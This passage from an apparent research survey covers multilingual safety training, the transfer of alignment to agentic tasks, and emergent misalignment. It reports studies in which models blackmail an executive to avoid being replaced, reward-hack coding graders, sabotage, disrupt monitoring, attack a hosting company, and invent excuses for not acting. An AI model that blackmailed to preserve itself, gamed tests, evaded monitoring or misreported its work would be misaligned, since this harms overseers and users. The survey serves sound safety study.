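*Reward-gap optimization* starts from how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one:

gap = average log-probability per token of the safe answer − the same average for the unsafe answer

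A token is a word or piece of a word. *MPO* reports an average gap of 1.58 for Llama-3.1-8B in English, which makes each token of the safe answer about 4.9 times as likely as a token of the unsafe one. In Swahili, the gap is 0.05, a factor of only 1.05. The method trains the model to bring its gap in other languages closer to the English one:

minimize (β · target-language gap − English gap)² + change in the model's internal representation of English requests

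The English gap comes from a fixed copy of the original model, and β adjusts the scale. The last term protects the model's English behavior.

The researchers translated 100 English preference pairs into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili, which gave them 700 pairs including the originals. On MultiJail, Llama's failure rate in Swahili fell from 37.8% to 10.8%, but standard DPO on the same pairs only lowered it to 37.1%. Swahili examples alone were therefore not enough to make the model refuse these requests. DPO worked better on an easier set, where failures in Swahili fell from 48.6% to 18.2%.

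*Self-distillation* trains one copy of a model to match another copy's predictions, without requiring example answers. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave one copy, the teacher, a harmful request in both English and the target language, with an instruction to reason in English and reply in the target language. The other copy, the student, received only the target-language request. Training moved the student's prediction for each token closer to the teacher's, with extra weight on tokens where the teacher was confident and the student disagreed.

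The method relies on the model already behaving safely in English. It also needs good translations of the requests, though not of the answers.

*Consistency training* trains a model to respond the same way to a request in different languages. Yuyan Bu and colleagues presented a version of it at a machine learning conference in 2026. Qin and colleagues point out that it reduces the need for answers in low-resource languages but still depends on English ones.

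*Shared-pathway training* changes only the parts of a model that seem most involved in refusal. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for internal units that matter when the model refuses harmful requests but not when it answers harmless ones. They traced connections between these units across layers. Some connections appeared in both English and other languages, and disabling them made refusals much rarer. The researchers trained the model on safety examples in English and other languages but updated only the weights associated with the English pathways, less than 1% of the model.

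The template method in *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026) tries to produce better training examples for each language. It replaces the harmful details of an English request with placeholders, translates the remaining text, and fills the placeholders in the target language. Filling them with harmless details produces matching requests that the model should answer, and some harmful versions refer to local groups or events. Training on both kinds of request gives the model examples of answering as well as refusing in each language.

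The training data came from 2,000 English requests expanded into 44 languages. The tests used different requests in up to 60 languages, so at least 16 of those languages were not in the training data.

### Results in languages left out of training

The table compares the methods on languages left out of their safety training. The starting rates come from different models and tests, so comparing the two values in a cell is more reliable than comparing rows. A dash means the method's main tests don't measure over-refusal.

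| Method | Languages in training | Failures in unseen languages | Over-refusal | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-gap optimization (*MPO*) | English and 6 others | 28.9% → 12.1%, in tests by Qin and colleagues with 4 training languages | – | Knowledge −0.7 points, mathematics +4.5 |
| Self-distillation (Qin and colleagues) | English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali | 28.9% → 2.5% | – | Knowledge unchanged, mathematics +2.1 points |
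| Shared-pathway training (Miao and colleagues) | English and others, leaving out one language at a time | 10.1% → 3.9% | Llama 6.4% → 4.0%; Qwen 1.6% → 5.6% | Knowledge −0.5 points, mathematics +0.3 |
| Templates and DPO (*How I Aligned Your Model*) | 44 languages | Gains close to those in trained languages | Llama 4.5% → 5.3%; Olmo 2.7% → 19.8% | Knowledge −8.4 points, mathematics −15.5 |

The changes in ability were measured on small Llama models, with a different set of exams for each method. The figures for self-distillation come from the version that trains on the student's own answers. Qin and colleagues count both harmful and unusable answers as failures.

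The six unseen languages were Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. Self-distillation reduced Llama-3-8B's failure rate in Swahili from 69.5% to 4.1%, the strongest result among these methods for transfer to an unseen low-resource language.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning in the same four training languages also carried over to most of the unseen languages. Failure rates were below 7% in five of them but remained at 50.8% in Swahili. The training also badly damaged the model in a way that safety scores alone don't measure. Its score on a multilingual knowledge exam fell from 48.2% to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

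Some failures in unseen languages have little to do with safety. After self-distillation on answers from the teacher, Qwen-3-8B still failed 63.8% of the time in Swahili, with 57.1% of its answers unusable and only 6.7% unsafe. The model could reason safely in English but often couldn't write a valid Swahili reply, so it needed to get better at Swahili before more safety training could help much.

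Miao and colleagues applied shared-pathway training to Gemma-2-9B, leaving out Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali in turn, and tested the model on the missing language. Failures on MultiJail fell from 13.7% to 2.9% in Nepali, but only from 13.0% to 7.3% in Bengali. The model received safety examples in several other languages, so these results don't show how well English training alone would work.

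In a separate comparison, training Gemma's pathways on English examples alone reduced its average failure rate on MultiJail from 12.3% to 3.9%, and adding other languages reduced it to 2.3%. English alone worked much less well in Qwen3-8B, which ended with a failure rate of 23.4%, compared with 8.3% after training in several languages. Qwen's reported starting rate ranges from 15.2% to 43.9% across comparisons, so it isn't clear whether the English training helped at all.

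Choosing the right pathways also matters less in some models than in others. Gemma's failure rate on MultiJail was 2.5% both after shared-pathway training and after LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights. The rates were 5.0% and 5.9%, respectively, for Llama, and 8.3% and 24.9% for Qwen.

### Safety gains that come from refusing more

The template experiments show that a fall in harmful compliance isn't enough, because the model may also start refusing harmless requests. After supervised fine-tuning, harmful compliance in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, but over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. A round of DPO on the model's own answers then lowered these rates to 2.9% and 19.8%.

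A measure similar to refusal selectivity is the share of harmful requests that the model did not harmfully comply with, minus the share of harmless requests it refused. Olmo scored 75.8 points before training, 67.3 after fine-tuning and 77.3 after DPO, a net gain of only 1.5 points. Llama-3.1-8B improved much more, from 79.6 points to 92.7, because its over-refusal ended up only slightly higher than before.

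Olmo's true improvement may be larger than measured. When human experts checked a sample of the test requests, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, so some of the refusals that counted against Olmo may have been reasonable.

The template method also shows the largest drop in ability in the table, with Llama's arithmetic score falling from 84.0% to 68.5%. The researchers suggest that the general instruction data they mixed into the training may have been partly responsible, so the drop isn't necessarily a result of learning to refuse in more languages.

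### What predicts transfer

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the smaller Llama model on one language at a time. Each run used the same number of pairs, so differences between the runs are not due to the amount of data.

The resource level of the training language made a large difference. Average harmful compliance in the other 11 languages was 2.7% after English training, 3.7% after French, 16.0% after Lithuanian and 22.0% after Latvian. Even in Latvian, the rate was lower after English training (6.2%) than after Latvian training (8.1%). The model's better command of English may have helped it learn a more general rule, or the English examples may have been better. Resource level isn't a perfect guide, however, because average harmful compliance in the other languages was higher after Italian training (11.4%) than after Polish training (8.6%).

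Training in a related language helped in some cases. After training in Slovak, harmful compliance was 4.6% in Czech but averaged 11.7% across all the other languages. After training in Portuguese, it was 2.1% in Spanish, compared with an average of 12.1%. But it was 13.9% in Italian, which is also closely related to Portuguese, and training in Latvian left a rate of 18.0% in Lithuanian. Training in English instead of Portuguese gave a lower rate in Spanish, 0.4%. Relatedness alone is therefore not a good reason for a developer choosing one training language to pick a close relative of the target over English.

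**Larger models** did not reliably transfer their safety training better than smaller ones. After English-only training, the 70B Llama model complied with harmful requests in low-resource languages more often than the 8B model did. The larger model benefited much more from examples in the target languages, perhaps because it understood those languages better. In Li and colleagues' invented format, Llama3-70B kept its exam scores within 3 points of those in ordinary English, but its rate of harmful compliance rose from 2% to 63%.

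The effect of **data amount** is harder to judge, because training on all 12 European languages uses 12 times as many pairs as training on English alone. In low-resource languages, the extra data helped the larger Llama model but not the smaller one. The training method can matter more than the number of examples. With reward-gap optimization, just 100 pairs per language produced large gains in Swahili, while DPO on the same pairs barely changed the MultiJail result.

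## Experiments on alignment training that must carry from conversation to agentic tasks

Developers need safety training to keep working when the type of task changes, as well as when the language or format of a request does. In an *agentic task*, a model takes actions with tools over many steps, such as managing a company's email or repairing software. But safety training has consisted mostly of conversations.

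Often nobody asks an agent to do anything harmful, but it comes across an opportunity for misconduct during legitimate work. In a widely used test that Lynch and colleagues published in 2025, a model handles email for a fictional company. It learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. Refusal rates can't measure this conduct, so researchers count the runs in which the model takes the harmful action.

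### Misconduct learned from cheating on code

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score from a grader without doing the intended work. For example, a model that has to write a program might make the testing software stop early and report success. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when training rewards such cheating:

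1. They told a model about several ways to cheat, either in hints in the prompt or in synthetic documents that it read during an earlier stage of training.
2. They trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked.
3. After it had learned to cheat, they tested it on unrelated tasks and found broad misconduct, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious people.
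4. They then gave it ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts and repeated the tests.

The safety training removed the misconduct from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests, according to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). At 70%, a model that had misbehaved in 40% of runs would still misbehave in 28%. This is the highest figure for any test, so less of the misconduct usually remained.

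Misconduct learned in coding tasks spread to conversation, but good conduct learned in conversation only partly spread to agentic tasks. This looks like the uneven transfer across languages, except that it compares two kinds of trained conduct rather than comparing conduct with skill. The coding training may also have been longer or more intense than the safety training, which could explain some of the difference.

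MacDiarmid and colleagues found that safety training on more varied prompts worked, as expected from the coverage argument, and that preventing the cheating also helped. In a third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, researchers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it doesn't learn to cheat against its instructions. This reduced misconduct by 75–90%. But when the researchers instead added the permission to finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on them, misconduct persisted, especially in agentic tests.

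### Weaker effects in other models

Anthropic's result depends on training data and models that outsiders can't inspect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first three steps in March 2026 with four open models, two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS. It used competitive programming problems vulnerable to three cheats.

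When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat anyway in most training settings. When the models' only information about the cheats came from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The resulting misconduct was much less consistent than in Anthropic's experiment. In the four Olmo runs based on documents, the models gave misaligned answers to 1.5–7.5% of questions in two question sets. They disrupted a monitoring system 4–15% of the time and framed a colleague 15–65% of the time, so most of the overall increase came from the framing test.

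The published averages for these runs range from 5.7% to 12.8%. Each is the sum of the four rates divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers had dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four gives 9% to 19%. But some of this misconduct may not come from cheating, because a copy of the smaller Olmo model trained the same way but with the cheats disabled also became slightly more misaligned.

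Golechha and colleagues offer possible reasons for the weaker effect. Three cheats are easy to memorize, so their models may have learned only those cheats rather than a general disposition to cheat. Weaker models may also not associate cheating with bad character, or may lack a strong enough sense of being a particular assistant to conclude that they are a bad one. The researchers also used a stricter judge, after finding that the original tests sometimes counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned.

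They gave the models no safety training after the cheating, so they tested how misconduct spreads but not whether chat training repairs it. Dubiński and colleagues come closer to testing this. They took GPT-4o models that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code and trained them on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When told to format their answers as Python code, they gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, ten times as often.

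That is about 10 of the 2,400 answers, a far smaller remainder than MacDiarmid and colleagues found. The test also used the same questions in a code-like format and involved no actions. It supports the idea that misconduct can survive in situations that resemble the harmful training, but not that most of it usually does.

Anthropic later found a larger effect in a stronger model. The company trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in environments that encouraged reward hacking, then gave it a task in a simplified simulation that it could finish only by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did.

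### Near-copies of the test and conversations about ethics

Claude 4, Anthropic's main model family in mid-2025, sometimes chose blackmail in the email test. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe in *Teaching Claude Why* how Anthropic tried to correct this. They measured misconduct as the average rate across three tests, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

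The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on near-copies of the tests. In one, an AI system that assesses damage to ship propellers gets a chance to sabotage a rival system. They generated about 10,000 transcripts of this kind and kept only those in which the model behaved well. Even so, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then improved the responses without changing the type of scenario. They told the model generating the examples to think about the role of AI agents, act openly and oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the new model would learn to reason this way without being told. The new responses explained why the misconduct would be wrong, whereas the old ones had often completed the task and ignored the chance to misbehave.

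Their best dataset was less similar to the tests. In it, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and the model gives a careful answer. The model uses no tools and makes no decision of its own.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies with good conduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies with good conduct and better reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
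| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Conversations giving ethical advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice conversations achieved the same result as the larger set of near-copies with one twenty-eighth of the text. The model trained on the advice conversations also did better in an automated assessment of many other kinds of misconduct. Training on near-copies can make a model look safer in the test than it is elsewhere. Anthropic used near-copies to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never chose blackmail but misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in that training.

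The advice conversations differed from the near-copies in the type of situation, but they also had better answers. A model compared each draft answer with the relevant part of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written description of the behavior it wants, and then rewrote the answer. Without this rewriting, training on the advice conversations left misconduct at 19%, slightly worse than the first set of near-copies. The quality of the answers therefore seems to have mattered more than the type of situation.

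These results are evidence that safety training in conversation can carry over to agentic tasks. The advice conversations taught Claude a way of reasoning about dilemmas that it could also use when it had tools, whereas the ordinary-English refusals in the invented-format experiment mostly repeated what the model already did.

The experiment doesn't show whether a skill would have transferred better than the alignment training did. To find out, researchers could teach a model a new skill, such as an unfamiliar accounting rule, through the same amount of conversational training, then test whether the model uses it in agentic work.

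### Reversion to pretraining habits

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded it, training for other skills might have caused it as a side effect, or safety training might not have covered such situations. They favor the third explanation. They suggest that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when safety training provides too little guidance. It may read the email scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and act like the AI characters in science fiction, many of whom behave badly.

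A simple way to write the hypothesis is

misconduct = (1 − coverage) · pretraining rate

where coverage is the share of situations in which safety training determines the model's behavior, and the pretraining rate is how often it would misbehave without that training. The formula assumes that the model always behaves well in covered situations. If the pretraining rate is 44% and coverage is 50%, misconduct is 22%. Raising coverage to 80% lowers it to about 9%, halving the pretraining rate lowers it to 11%, and doing both lowers it to about 4%.

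In one of several tests of the hypothesis, the researchers used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This makes sense if the model had learned to behave well as Claude in particular and relied on more general expectations about AI for other characters. But it still misbehaved fairly often under its own name.

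They also trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AI systems that behaved well, followed by general chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet misconduct fell significantly. The result supports the hypothesis, although the stories may also have taught good conduct directly and so increased coverage.

The evidence against the other two explanations is weaker. Misconduct fell during further reinforcement learning even in a model without the new training, which the researchers interpret as a sign that reinforcement learning wasn't causing the misconduct. But they ran this test only in environments aimed at harmlessness, so it can't rule out misconduct as a side effect of training on coding or other skills, the effect that MacDiarmid and colleagues had produced.

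Developers can broaden the coverage of alignment training without building realistic agentic tasks. Kutasov and colleagues took chat environments containing harmful requests, added descriptions of tools, and made the system prompts more varied and complex. The users' requests stayed the same, and the model never needed the tools. Training on these environments still reduced misconduct in the agentic tests slightly faster than training on the plain chat environments.

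Adding unused tools to some examples separates "behave well" from "behave well when there are no tools", much as moving the coin did in CoinRun. But the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time, so the tools may not have caused the improvement.

### Identical examples and different lessons

The formula treats pretraining habits and safety training as separate influences. *Midtraining*, training on documents between pretraining and fine-tuning, may also change what a model learns from later examples. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this with preferences about cheese.

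The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different *model specification*, a written description of how a model should behave. Both specifications included the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. In one, the reason given was valuing affordable goods, and in the other it was a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

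The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. Both generalized less well without the cheese conversations. Like English-only refusal training, these conversations were consistent with several values, and the documents determined which one the model learned.

The researchers next tried the method on agentic misconduct. They wrote a specification about self-preservation that explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why it is dangerous to assume that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two models on documents about the specification, then on single-turn conversations that followed it. To test each model, they put it in charge of a company's email and gave it opportunities to leak data or endanger an employee to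 avoid being replaced.

| Model | Before training | Conversations with written reasoning | Documents, then conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

For Qwen2.5, the combination reduced misconduct more than the simple formula predicts. Conversations alone left 48/68, or about 71%, of the original misconduct. If the documents had an independent effect, they alone would have had to lower misconduct to about 7% for the combined rate to be 5%. But Li, Wichers and colleagues report that neither stage alone came close to the combined result. The documents seem to have made the conversations more effective, as in the cheese experiment. The formula can account for the Qwen3 figures, since documents alone would only have had to lower misconduct to 27%.

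The advantage also depended on how many conversations the models received. With documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one fortieth as many conversations to reach the same misconduct rate. When the researchers gave Qwen3 up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, misconduct approached zero with or without the documents. It would take a harder test to tell whether the documents still helped.

In a further experiment, the researchers compared three specifications with the same five core rules. One had only the rules, one explained the reasons for them, and one broke them into many more detailed rules. Both longer versions led to less misconduct than the rules alone. With only the five rules, the models sometimes reinterpreted a safety policy to justify a harmful action. Explanations reduced the rate of this from 20% to 2% in Qwen2.5 and from 6% to 0% in Qwen3, while detailed rules reduced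 it to 12% and 2%. Explanations helped more, but because detailed rules also helped, the results suggest that part of the benefit came from covering more cases.

### Evidence from constitution documents and Gemini

Kutasov and colleagues also used documents to teach a model Claude's constitution. Training on these documents and on fictional stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less. But some models received more text than others, which could explain both their better recall and their lower rate of blackmail, so the correlation doesn't prove that knowing the constitution improves conduct.

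Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar attempt with Gemini 3 Flash. The team trained the model on documents about its desired traits and on single-turn conversations in which it gave difficult advice, then tested it in four unfamiliar settings, two of them agentic. The conversations improved its behavior in all four, so the result from *Teaching Claude Why* is less likely to depend on something specific to Claude.

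The documents helped in most of the tests but were much harder to get right. For many weeks, the team got no benefit from them and often damaged the model's abilities. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Results improved when the team started from a model that had not yet had chat training and made the documents more natural and specific, though it didn't test each change separately.

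Google DeepMind also found a way agentic tests can mislead. Training on conversations without tools sometimes made Gemini worse at using tools, and a model that can't use a tool may invent an excuse for not acting, which a test could count as a principled refusal. Similarly, a model can look safe in Telugu because it can't write a coherent answer. Mixing in ordinary training data helped preserve the model's abilities, and the final versions showed little overall loss on chat and coding tests.

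Training on good values can also have side effects on behavior. In one early version, examples meant to teach Gemini when to ask for clarification made it do so even for "What is 1+1?". *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) mentions an experiment in which training on various beneficial values made models more sycophantic. So a drop in blackmail doesn't by itself show that the intended values transferred.

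### Documents that changed little beyond their own scenarios

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a much less encouraging result. It used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that training a model on text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems pushes the model's choices in the same direction. The documents described AI systems choosing between good and bad actions, in forms such as news articles, research papers, film plots and textbook chapters.

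OpenAI prepared three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its 2025 reasoning models. The first was trained on 230,000 documents describing AI systems that chose well, the second on the same number describing systems that chose badly, and the third on neither set. Each set contained about 340 million tokens. All three versions then had the same reasoning training, which covered mathematics, coding and question answering but not safety. Afterward they scored similarly on science and programming tests, so differences in their behavior are unlikely to come from differences in skill.

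The effect of the documents weakened as the tests became less similar to them:

- On multiple-choice questions about the kinds of scenarios in the documents, the version that had read about good conduct did best and the version that had read about bad conduct did worst.
- On questions drawn from an AI safety textbook, the differences were smaller.
- In seven chat tests, the two versions with extra documents usually had similar scores. Both did at least as well as the version without them.
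- In agentic tests of secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding problems, the three versions had no significant average difference.

In one chat test of concern for human well-being in difficult situations, the version trained on documents about bad conduct did better than the one trained on documents about good conduct. OpenAI suggests that documents about misconduct may make the problem more salient and help the model learn good conduct later. That would also explain why both kinds of document sometimes helped.

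The result is a problem for a simple version of the reversion hypothesis. These models had no safety training, so coverage was close to zero and their habits from earlier training should have had the most influence. Changing those habits should then have made a large difference in agentic tests. One possible reply is that the reasoning training, which included a lot of coding, taught the models how to behave in such tasks, which would have made them less likely to fall back on stories about AI.

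### Why midtraining worked in some studies

The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | *Model Spec Midtraining* | *Teaching Claude Why* | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Explanations of a specification about self-preservation | Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI | Scenarios in which AI systems choose well or badly |
| Model at the start | Already trained to follow instructions | Pretrained only | Pretrained only |
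| Later training | Conversations that follow the specification | General conversations, then harmlessness training in some runs | Reasoning training without safety examples |
| Main agentic tests | Harmful actions to avoid replacement | Blackmail, sabotage and framing | Secret rule-breaking and cheating on code |
| Effect | Misconduct 68% → 5% and 54% → 7% | Blackmail 65% → 19% | No significant average difference |

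The lack of aligned conversations is probably the most important difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, documents alone also did far worse than documents followed by conversations. OpenAI left out safety examples to isolate the effect of the documents, but if documents mainly affect how a model interprets later examples, this removed the stage that makes them most useful. The missing conversations can't be the whole explanation, because the stories in *Teaching Claude Why* reduced misconduct even when only general chat training followed.

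However, those stories were not followed by extensive reasoning training, which may erase the effect of documents. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) found that the advantage from documents meant to instill a value disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI ran a harder test, in which the training after the documents did not directly reward good conduct.

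The documents also differed in content. The specification and the constitution describe how the model should behave and why, while OpenAI's documents mostly describe other AI systems in particular situations. A model could learn from OpenAI's documents what AI systems tend to do without learning what it should do. But those documents also included reasons for rejecting the alternative action, and some of Anthropic's stories were about other AI systems too. The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, since OpenAI used 340 million tokens, compared with 41 million for the specification and 14 million for the first set of stories.

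Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of the blackmail scenario, on which the model that had read about good conduct did best of the three. This was one of the few clear benefits, and blackmail is also the main measure of success for the constitution documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating, which is closer to what OpenAI's coding tests measure. The specification about self-preservation directly addressed the motives its tests were meant to provoke.

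The timing of the documents in training could matter too, but the evidence is mixed. In a discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one of the researchers said that they normally apply the method before any chat training, but made an exception for the agentic tests to see whether it could fix models that had already been trained. OpenAI suggests that adding documents earlier might have a more lasting effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding them later changed a base model's behavior more, although that comparison came before any chat or reasoning training.

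To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one base model on either the specification documents or OpenAI's scenarios and add aligned conversations for half of each group. They would then give every copy the same reasoning training and run the blackmail and coding tests. If the scenarios worked in the copies that had aligned conversations but not in the others, the lack of those conversations would explain OpenAI's result. If the specification documents lost their effect after reasoning training, the success of midtraining in the other studies would depend on those models not yet having been trained to reason.

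## Experiments in which narrow training changes conduct broadly

When Anthropic's models learned to cheat on coding tasks, they also began to misbehave in unrelated tasks. Researchers have produced a similar effect with much simpler training. This effect is the best evidence against the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because if a few thousand examples about one subject can change a model's conduct in many others, then conduct can also generalize far beyond its training.

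### Broad misconduct from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws, without being asked to and without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model sometimes gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts or praised Nazis. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

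The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. The flawed code alone therefore didn't cause the misconduct, which seemed to depend on what writing the code implied about the assistant.

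*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree after the same kind of training, so the loss of safety training doesn't fully explain the misconduct.

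"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" reports an experiment that trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The grader gave only a number for each answer, which contains far less information than a written example, but the model still became broadly misaligned. The paper suggests that training may have drawn on a representation of bad character that the model already had.

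### The persona hypothesis

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this idea into a general account. To predict text, a model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters behave. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what sort of character the assistant is:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) · P(examples | character)

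The invented numbers below show how this could make a narrow lesson broad. Suppose a model sees three examples of code with hidden flaws.

| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing each flaw | Probability after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 99.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious in general | 0.1% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Malicious only in Python code | 0.0001% | 100% | 0.1% |

The third character starts with a very low probability because hardly anyone in the pretraining text is kind and honest except when writing Python. Owain Evans, who worked on the original study, makes this argument in an interview with Qureshi (2026). More flawed code would never favor the third character over the second, because both would write it. A helpful character would also write flawed code if a user asked for it, so examples containing such requests are weak evidence about the assistant's character.

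The hypothesis can explain some strange results, although training doesn't literally perform this calculation. Evans's team trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless personal facts, such as a favorite composer, that together matched Adolf Hitler. The model began to identify as Hitler and express his political views, which the team had deliberately left out of the training examples. It did this only when a prompt used the same distinctive format as the 90 examples.

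If the hypothesis is right, it weakens Soares's argument that general skill has a common structure and goals do not. A model's character would affect its conduct in many domains, so training in one domain could change its conduct in the others. But emergent misalignment shows such a change moving a model away from its developers' intentions, so it doesn't resolve Soares's doubt about whether anything pulls a model toward them.

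### Evidence from inside the models

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features people can try to interpret. Among 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The one with the strongest effect was most active on pretraining passages quoting morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

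Some of the o3-mini models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single features in four open models, which then gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They traced these features to web documents with recurring stories about villains and domination.

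Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before harmful training begins. An unmodified 14-billion-parameter Qwen model received the same text twice, once with a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and Nadaf recorded how the activations differed. Removing these differences from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, while removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the differences to the unmodified model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

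But the removal also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice. The experiment therefore shows that this structure is involved in learning the bad conduct, but not that it makes narrow training change conduct broadly.

### Results that don't fit a single villain

The contrast between insecure code and code for a security class is less reliable than it first seemed. In Nadaf's runs, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5–8.0% for models trained on the educational version, which is the opposite of the order the persona hypothesis predicts.

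In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers reported being misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models after training on 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates of misbehavior could misbehave in very different ways. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests a further process, in which harmful training damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. Part of its evidence is that a misaligned model answered less consistently when it played the same role repeatedly.

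These findings count against the idea that a single villainous persona explains every case, but they don't change the main finding that narrow training can change conduct broadly. The change also crosses languages. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* describes small multilingual models that became misaligned after harmful training in English. The misalignment appeared in all eight languages tested, including Hausa and Yoruba, and was stronger in languages whose internal representations overlapped more with a shared misalignment direction. English training can therefore change conduct in low-resource languages, where English refusal training often carries over poorly.

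### Good conduct from narrow training

Wang and colleagues also reversed the effect. They took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 good examples. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code.

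Recovery may not always be so easy. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) put models through repeated cycles of harmful and corrective training, and found that rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Even where recovery is real, the model is returning to conduct it had already learned, which is probably easier than learning something new.

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) is a better test because the researchers tried to improve a model that no one had damaged first. They described 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and 12 domains, such as law, education and engineering. A language model used these descriptions to write conversations and criteria for grading the answers. In one, a user can't find a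 medical study that the assistant cited earlier, and to answer well the assistant has to withdraw the claim.

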